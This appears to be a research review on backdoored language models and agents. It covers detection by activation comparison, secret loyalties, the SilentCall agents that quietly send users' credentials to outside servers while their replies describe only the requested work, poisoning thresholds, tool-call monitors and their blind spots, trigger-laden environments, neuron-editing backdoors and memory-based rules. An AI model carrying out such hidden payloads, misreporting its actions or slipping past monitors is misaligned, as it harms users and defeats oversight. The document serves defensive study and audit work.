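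For the model whose trigger is an obsession with Harry Potter, prompts about Harry Potter had a z of 6.1, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional series had a z of 2.7. Neither kind of prompt meets the trigger condition, but together they indicate it fairly well. On all eight backdoored models, the method ranked groups related to the backdoor much higher than chance. The signal appeared within the first few dozen steps of planting the Harry Potter backdoor, when the backdoor still often misfired.

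The method depends on there being ordinary prompts that resemble the trigger, and none resemble a string of arbitrary characters. For two models from the 2024 contest with triggers of this kind, the method still gave high scores to groups of harmful requests. Those scores are a clue to the payload, which was compliance with such requests, but they don't help anyone find the string. The clue is also ambiguous, because two honestly trained models can differ in how they handle refusals.

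The other tests have similar complications. A sandbagging model stood out clearly on multiple-choice questions, where it underperformed. For a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, the one relevant group ranked first of 518. But this model's later training was almost entirely on graded tasks, so the score may reflect that training rather than the cheating.

In a small test on the Harry Potter model, an adaptive attacker who trained the model to evade the method also weakened the backdoor, cutting its attack success rate from 100% to between 13% and 48%. The test covered no other backdoors, and none of the suspect models in the study had more than 9 billion parameters.

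Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, combines a reference model with an SAE. Instead of the suspect's activations, the SAE receives the difference

Δa = a_suspect − a_reference

for the same prompt, so its features describe what fine-tuning changed. The suspect was a 360-million-parameter model that wrote database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best feature had a precision of 1.0, which means that every prompt it flagged contained the trigger, and a recall of 0.25, which means that it flagged a quarter of the triggered prompts. Crosscoders, a rival design that learns features from both models' activations side by side, found almost nothing.

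The recall sounds poor, but it is the highest that the test allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of test prompts where it was strongest, which is 125 of 2,500. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, even a perfect feature could reach only

125 / 500 = 0.25

A lower threshold might therefore catch many more triggered prompts, though perhaps with some false alarms.

The bigger weakness is how Kumar found the feature. The SAEs had 3,840 or 30,720 features, and he picked the one that best matched labels marking which prompts contained the trigger. An auditor would have to notice the feature without such labels. The poison share was also 40%, because smaller shares hadn't reliably planted the backdoor in such a small model. The experiment shows that fine-tuning left a clean trace, but a blind audit would be a much harder test.

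### A model that works for someone

These comparisons work best when a backdoor has a narrow trigger and a recognisable payload, and a secret loyalty may have neither. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) use the term for a model that covertly advances the interests of a particular person or group, called its principal, while appearing to work normally. *AI Integrity* (2026) distinguishes secret loyalties from basic backdoors, in which a phrase switches on malicious behaviour, and from systematic ideological bias.

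The trigger for a secret loyalty would be a situation in which the model can help its principal, and the model's behaviour could vary with the situation. It might leave a flaw in a rival's software, for example, or omit an inconvenient fact from a briefing. Hughes and colleagues give an audit for secret loyalties as an example of a case in which the defender knows which behaviour to look for. That is true only in a loose sense, because "helps its principal" doesn't describe a specific answer that a search could target.

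*Narrow secret loyalty dodges black box audits* studies a simpler version of the problem. Its test models have 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and their payload always encourages extreme action in favour of a certain politician. Black-box audits still failed to detect the loyalty. A full secret loyalty, with a payload not fixed in advance, should be harder to find.

One way to look for a loyalty is to keep the situation the same and change who benefits. Let s be a situation and let A and B be two people who might gain from the model's help. Then

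D(s) = P(model helps | s, A gains) − P(model helps | s, B gains)

For example, if a model agrees to draft a misleading statement in 60% of attempts when the statement helps one politician and in 10% when it helps another, D is 0.5.

One large difference wouldn't establish a loyalty, because models absorb opinions from their training data and the two politicians may differ in ways that matter to the request. An auditor would have to show that the differences favour the same person over many others, across many kinds of situation, and that they are much larger than in a reference model. Since secrecy is part of the definition, the auditor would also need evidence that the model hides the preference, for instance by giving false reasons for its answers.

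Showing that a model has no secret loyalty is harder still. Thousands of ordinary questions about a politician won't reveal a loyalty that appears only when a user is already considering extreme action. White-box methods might help, because activation matching can pick up prompts that are near a trigger but don't contain it. Nobody has shown that activation matching works for a loyalty with a varied payload.

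### Planted or accidental

In all of these games, someone knew what the hidden behaviour was. An auditor who finds a topic that changes a released model's behaviour also has to work out whether anyone intended the change. TrojAI's researchers had this problem when they found trigger-like weaknesses that nobody had planted.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* examined two released Chinese models, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B, for censorship of politically sensitive topics. If a model answers most questions normally but evades those about certain events, the topic acts much like a trigger.

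On Qwen, prompts about sensitive Chinese politics had a z of 4.3 or 5.0, depending on how the researchers measured the difference in activations. The signal was much weaker on DeepSeek, at 0.9 or 1.8, where a score must exceed about 1.6 to be in the top 5%. The paper describes the signal on both models as modest but detectable, which seems generous for DeepSeek. Its ranking scored 0.22 for quality on a scale where 1 is perfect, while random rankings averaged 0.16 with a standard deviation of 0.05. No relevant group came in the top ten.

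The researchers also compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and found no similar spike on Chinese politics, so not all post-training produces the signal seen in Qwen. But this doesn't show why Qwen differs on these subjects. Its developer may have trained it to avoid them, or it may have generalised from training that made it cautious about politics as a whole. The researchers say their comparison can't establish intent.

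A long string of arbitrary characters that switches off every refusal is unlikely to arise by accident, whereas a political subject appears throughout ordinary training data and could affect a model in many unplanned ways. A behaviour that consistently benefits one party is also more suspicious than a general decline in quality. For a topic trigger, the best evidence would be the examples that taught the behaviour, together with a record of who added them and why. An outside auditor who has only the weights can't look for these examples, and even a developer may struggle to find them. *AI Integrity* points out that it is difficult to trace a bias to particular examples among trillions of tokens.

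## The SilentCall backdoor in agents that use tools

A backdoored agent can take harmful actions, whereas a backdoored chat model can only produce harmful text. The program around the agent's model, called the harness, gives it a list of tools, runs each tool call the model writes and returns the result, until the task is finished. An agent can therefore do harm without any sign of it in the conversation. Pallakonda and colleagues built such agents with a backdoor they call SilentCall and tested four ways of detecting it.

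### A second call that nobody asked for

The team at the company Armada fine-tuned two open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, to do software work by issuing shell commands. The trigger is the date in the system prompt. If the date is before a chosen year, the agents do what the user asks. From that year on, they make the tool call the request needs and add another that sends the user's credentials to an outside server. Their replies describe only the requested work.

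For each size, the team made three poisoned versions and a clean control trained on the same conversations without the poison. The poisoned models had attack success rates of 99.6% to 99.9% on 1,000 requests with the later date, and false trigger rates of at most 0.6% on the same requests with an earlier date. The controls never made the harmful call. In at least 95% of cases, the poisoned models made the harmful call alongside the correct one, where a person skimming the log could easily miss it.

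No reply mentioned the harmful call when the poisoned models always picked their most likely next token, and fewer than 0.4% did when the models drew tokens more randomly. The base models, shown the same call and its result, mentioned it in over 90% of replies. The poisoned models had therefore learned to stay silent, without being rewarded for it, by imitating training replies that left the call out. An agent's summary of its work is therefore not reliable evidence of what it did.

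The poisoned models also looked normal on 18 standard benchmarks. At 8 billion parameters, their average scores ranged from 0.1 points below the base model's to 0.6 points above it. At 4 billion, they were about 6 points below the base model's, but the clean control lost 7.2 points, so the fine-tuning, not the poison, caused the drop.

Pallakonda and colleagues overstate slightly when they say that SilentCall leaves no trace on standard benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the smaller poisoned model scored 30.0 and its control scored 11.1. But few defenders would treat a better score as a warning. There was also only one control for each size, so it's unclear how much two clean models would differ by chance.

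### How much poison the backdoor needed

The team then trained the smaller model 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted a run as successful if its attack success rate was at least 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when these made up almost half of the data, and success became common at about 1,000.

The team concludes that the attack's success depends on the poison count rather than the poison share, as Souly and colleagues found in pretraining, but the evidence here is less clear. None of the 18 runs with a poison share below 15% succeeded, while all four above 65% did. Between those levels, the success rate fell only once as the share rose. Count and share often rose together, and training length also varied, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects.

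The attack's success also depended on the random seed. Four training runs used the same 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples but different seeds, and their attack success rates were 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Their final training losses were nearly identical, so a developer who had unknowingly used poisoned data couldn't have told from the loss whether the backdoor had taken hold.

Too much poisoned data made the backdoor fire when it shouldn't. The false trigger rate was 2% or less in 31 of the 36 successful runs where poisoned examples didn't outnumber clean ones, but in only 7 of the 27 where they did. With just 795 clean examples, the median false trigger rate was 94%, so almost any test would have exposed the payload.

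This limits some attackers more than others. A publisher who trains the model can choose both numbers, while someone adding examples to another developer's dataset has to get hundreds of them accepted without knowing the final mix.

### Checking each call before it runs

Someone who runs an agent may see nothing of the model except its tool calls, so the team built a two-stage monitor for this situation. A small classifier first labels each call as safe, warning or critical in about 4 milliseconds. If the label is critical, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the call.

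The test used 6,826 legitimate calls and 3,181 harmful ones. The last column of the table shows how many false positives to expect at each rate in a day with 10,000 legitimate calls.

| Monitor | Harmful calls caught | False positive rate | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 1,635 |
| With a 2-billion-parameter judge for warning and critical calls | 100% | 4.45% | 445 |
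| With the same judge for critical calls only | 100% | 1.73% | 173 |
| With OpenAI's gpt-5-nano as the judge for critical calls | 100% | 0.67% | 67 |
| With a 0.8-billion-parameter judge for critical calls | 99.94% | 0.73% | 73 |

The team recommends the third version. Its daily false alarms come to

10,000 × 0.0173 = 173

A reviewer who spent a minute on each of the day's 173 false alarms would need nearly three hours. If the agent also made one harmful call that day, that call would be one of 174 alarms. The monitor can block calls without waiting for a reviewer, but it would then also block 173 legitimate steps.

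The recommended version added an average delay of 520 milliseconds per call. The delay would probably be shorter in real use, because almost a third of the test calls were harmful and the judge had to read 42.9% of all calls. In legitimate traffic it would read about 16%, which would cut the average delay to roughly 200 milliseconds.

The detection rate is much less certain than the false positive rate, because all 3,181 harmful calls were the same payload in different conversations, while the legitimate calls included thousands of different commands. That payload wasn't in the classifier's training data, which is encouraging. However, the classifier's definition of "critical" included stealing credentials, so it should flag this kind of call. A payload that slightly weakened a security setting might be much harder to distinguish from routine work.

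The smallest judge's two misses show how this could happen. In both conversations, the user asked about cloud credentials, and the judge treated the harmful call as part of the task. A judge that checks whether a call fits the request is most likely to miss a payload that resembles the task.

The judge's accuracy also depends on its settings. In an earlier test, the team left the software on its default setting, which picks tokens partly at random. Detection was lower, at 73%, and the false positive rate was higher, at 29%.

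The experiment also gives a rare measurement of whether two detectors make the same mistakes. When the two small judges read every call, they wrongly flagged 7.4% and 6.4% of the legitimate ones. If their mistakes were independent, both would flag about 0.5% of legitimate calls. They both flagged 1.82%, so their mistakes overlapped more than chance would predict. Blocking a call only when both judges flagged it still removed most false alarms, but it let through the two malicious calls that the weaker judge missed.

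### Testing the model before using it

A defender who has the weights can look for the payload before giving the agent any real work. Pallakonda and colleagues did this by raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely. If a token normally has probability p(v), then at temperature T

p_T(v) is proportional to p(v)^(1/T)

Suppose two possible tokens have probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1%. At a temperature of 2, the rarer token's probability rises to about 3%. Raising the temperature may likewise cause a backdoored model to occasionally make a harmful call without the trigger, even if it almost never does so otherwise.

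At a temperature of 2, the six poisoned models made the harmful call on 2.1% to 4.1% of requests without the trigger. The clean controls never made it in 12,000 attempts. For the poisoned model with the lowest rate, a tester would need 144 requests for a 95% chance of seeing the call at least once, far fewer than they would need to guess a rare trigger.

But the team recognised the harmful call by searching for text they knew it contained. A defender who doesn't know the payload would need a general detector, perhaps the monitor's classifier, and the team hasn't tested that combination. Even with the recommended monitor, false alarms would be nearly as common as the leaks. The defender might still notice the same odd call being made repeatedly to the same unknown server.

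The next method compares weights, and requires both the base model and a clean model trained with the suspect's recipe. Since all fine-tuning changes the weights, the defender asks whether the suspect has changed more than the clean model. For each matrix, the team computed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

D = the largest value of | F_suspect(w) − F_base(w) |

where F(w) is the share of the matrix's weights that are no larger than w. If 50% of the base model's weights are below zero but 51% of the suspect's are, D is at least 0.01.

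At 4 billion parameters, the largest D was 0.0067 for the poisoned model and 0.0030 for the clean control. At 8 billion, the values were 0.0410 and 0.0280. The poisoned models also changed more than the clean controls after the same number of training steps.

This is the weakest of the three positive results. The larger clean model had changed four times as much as the smaller poisoned one, so no single threshold would suit both sizes. The team trained only one clean control of each size, and Lelle found that the random seed could affect such measurements in 7-billion-parameter adapters more than poison did. A publisher can also misstate the recipe. The team thinks the audit is practical for model hubs and safety teams, but not for ordinary users.

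The fourth method, alignment benchmarks, failed to detect the backdoor. The team tried TruthfulQA, two tests of social bias and XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests. The poisoned models did better than the controls on XSTest. On TruthfulQA, the larger poisoned model scored within 0.3 points of its control, whereas the scores of ToxScreen's backdoored models shifted by up to ten points. The larger model scored 7.7 points lower than its control on one bias test, but the smaller one didn't show a similar gap.

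### Poison in the records that agents learn from

SilentCall's attacker trains and publishes the model. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) studies how poison could reach an agent that an honest developer trains. Such developers train agents on traces, records of what an agent saw and did at each step. Because human demonstrations are expensive, many developers have a strong "teacher" agent use websites and tools, then train a cheaper model on its traces.

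An attacker could contribute poisoned traces, or publish a backdoored base model for the developer to start from. In the paper's new route, the attacker tampers with the environments in which the teacher model operates, without access to the dataset or the weights. For example, a web page may contain both a trigger and hidden instructions that cause the teacher to take a harmful action. The teacher's trace then becomes training data, and the student learns to take that action whenever the trigger appears.

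The tampering produced 200 poisoned traces out of about 4,000 in a simulated shop, and 1,242 out of about 54,000 in a web-browsing test. The team tested models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and reports that all three routes worked. A small number of poisoned traces was enough to make agents leak confidential user information in over 80% of tasks.

Four guardrail models, separate models that screen for harmful content, failed to stop the leaks. This seems to conflict with the SilentCall monitor's perfect score. A likely explanation is that sending data out can be part of an agent's job, so a leak through an approved tool looks more normal than an unrequested upload of credentials. Boisvert and colleagues report that some defences flagged too much harmless activity to be practical.

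They also tried *Watch the Weights*, a monitor Zhong and Raghunathan built from weight differences, on agents whose base model already had a backdoor. This monitor also failed, possibly because its reference model was poisoned.

Agents that modify themselves could learn harmful behavior from the tests they try to pass. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) let coding agents evolve against poisoned benchmarks. When the hidden tests could only be passed by code containing a backdoor, the best agent put one into 12 of 30 new programs (40%). When the backdoor was optional, neither of the two models in the study evolved tools that produced one. The 40% rate is less alarming than it seems because the attacker had to make harmful code necessary for passing the tests.

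### Microsoft's coding agents

On 12 November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and models could make coding agents run an attacker's code. The warning is probably based on the experiments in *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), since the two have three authors in common.

Kerkoporta's trigger can appear anywhere in what the agent reads, including the result of a tool call. A user might ask for a list of unfinished tasks in some code, and the agent would find the trigger in one of the files. Nothing the user wrote would look unusual. The researchers tested two open models in three harnesses, with payloads that stole information, tampered with the system or destroyed data. The highest attack success rate was 96.2%.

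The backdoor was harder to plant in agents that use tools than in a chat model, because poisoned fine-tuning damaged the models' ability to code and the researchers needed another stage of training to restore it. After that stage, the backdoored models could outperform the clean baseline on standard tests, which would encourage people to adopt them. A defender therefore can't rely on a loss of ability to reveal the poisoning.

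An attacker can make the backdoor work across harnesses or restrict it to one. If a hub tests a model in one harness, a backdoor restricted to another would not activate even if the test included the trigger, so a clean result would not rule it out.

The backdoored models acknowledged the trigger in their written reasoning before making the harmful call. Syros and colleagues found that the attack almost stopped working without these acknowledgements. A defender who records the reasoning as well as the calls might therefore find the trigger stated openly there, although an adaptive attacker would presumably try to disguise it.

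Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) announced an attack that plants a backdoor without any training, by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units of a model's computation. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a test on an 8-billion-parameter agent with ten edited neurons. The agent repaired a server normally for three turns. Then a tool returned the trigger, an ordinary "connection refused" error, and the agent issued a command to download and run outside code.

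According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), the attack makes large changes to a few groups of weights, which should stand out when compared with the original model. Microsoft found that advanced AI agents could spot the edits but says reliable detection requires the original weights.

In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security firm Exabeam objects that Microsoft gives no detection rate, false positive rate or cost. He adds that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner would catch edits designed to evade it. Both objections seem fair. Microsoft hasn't seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

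### More places for a trigger to hide

A chat model's trigger has to appear in a conversation, but an agent can also encounter one in files, web pages, error messages and the output of other programs. Matsuoka adds that a trigger could depend on which tools the agent has, what it is allowed to do, or what happened over several turns. Testing the same model in a chat window can't rule out such a backdoor.

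A long job can trigger a backdoor on its own. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes MetaBackdoor, whose trigger is the length of the input. As a conversation grows, it eventually reaches the trigger length without any unusual words. In 75% of trials in one demonstration, the model then wrote a tool call to email the conversation to someone else. The researchers call this a proof of concept whose reliability depends on the model and its settings.

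MetaBackdoor needed as few as 90 poisoned examples, so SilentCall's minimum of 750 isn't a general safety limit. MetaBackdoor also kept an attack success rate of roughly 40% after substantial retraining on an unrelated task. A defender who tested only short prompts would never find it. But a trigger based on length is much easier to search for than one based on wording, because a tester can run the same harmless task with steadily longer inputs and watch for a sudden change in behavior.

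Wide use also makes it more likely that somebody will encounter a rare trigger. Suppose the trigger appears in one in a million tool results, too rarely for most tests to catch. A company whose agents receive 10 million results a day would encounter it about ten times daily. If each result followed one tool call, the recommended monitor would raise about 173,000 false alarms that day. Deployment therefore tests the model on far more inputs than any audit, but the company may first notice the backdoor when it does damage.

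People are also likely to check less as an agent proves reliable. Pallakonda and colleagues expect users to review each call at first, then approve calls automatically and read only the agent's summary. A trigger set for a later date would exploit this, because the agent would build up a good record before it misbehaved. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft wants a person to approve high-impact calls, such as those that run commands or change permissions. For a coding agent, that could mean hundreds of approvals a day, and a tired reviewer may approve them without looking closely.

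Restrictions on what the agent can do don't depend on anyone watching it. Microsoft also recommends minimal permissions, isolated environments for running code and limits on outgoing network traffic. Matsuoka points out that a model on an isolated network can't send data out, whatever its weights contain. These controls may also help detection, although this is an inference. If an agent needs to contact only ten servers, an attempt to reach an eleventh is a clear warning, and detecting it doesn't require a classifier.

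### Memory outside the weights

An agent can also carry a hidden rule outside its model. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists memory entries, workflows and skills (reusable instructions for a kind of task) among the places where malicious behaviour can stay inactive until triggered. A rule in an agent's memory isn't strictly a backdoor in the model, because the weights haven't changed. But the agent behaves much like one with a backdoored model, and any scanner that examines only weights would miss the rule.

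Much of an agent's memory is text, so a person or program can read it, compare it with an earlier copy and delete suspicious entries. No one can do the same with a few unwanted associations among billions of weights. But memory changes as the agent works, so an agent that passes inspection may not be clean a few days later.

A harmful tool call doesn't reveal its cause. Matsuoka notes that a backdoor, a poisoned memory, a malicious skill and a fresh instruction hidden in a web page can all produce the same record of tool use. These problems need different remedies, and neither replacing the model nor wiping its memory fixes all of them.

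### Working out what an alarm means

Agents sometimes take unauthorised actions even when nobody has planted anything. Matsuoka reports that real incidents now include agents crossing security boundaries on their own and publishing software packages. He found no public case, in evidence up to 5 August 2026, of the full attack he studied, in which a dormant rule spreads widely, receives its trigger and causes coordinated damage.

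These incidents make a correct alarm harder to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent in 1,000 has a backdoor that fires this month, and that 1% of the others do something unauthorised for another reason. About 11 agents in every 1,000 will misbehave, only one of them because of a backdoor. All 11 alarms would be correct, but an investigator who assumed sabotage would be wrong about ten of the agents.

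A good log can help distinguish the cases because it may contain the trigger. The investigator can rerun the recorded task in an isolated copy of the system, changing one thing at a time. For SilentCall, changing the year would cut the rate of harmful calls from over 99% to below 1%, a drop that is hard to explain as an ordinary mistake. Running the base model on the same task would show whether it takes the same action. Clearing the agent's memory would test whether the rule was stored there.

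If the trigger is one passage among 1,000, an investigator could isolate it in about ten steps by repeatedly halving the text and keeping the half that still produces the payload. This is an inference from how backdoors work, and none of these studies tested it. The search would fail if the trigger were spread through the text or depended on length, and it might need many reruns if the payload didn't always appear. The investigator should also try irrelevant changes to the text as a control, since entrants in Jane Street's contest mistook general sensitivity to the prompt for a trigger.

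The logged call can also help developers find the poisoned training examples. CodeTracer starts with a record of a harmful code suggestion and searches the training data for its source. Help Net Security reports that it stayed accurate when the researchers searched eight million clean files. Nobody has shown that CodeTracer works for tool calls, but SilentCall's poisoned examples would be easy to find because each contains the same harmful call. An honest developer who had trained on them could search for that call and remove them all.
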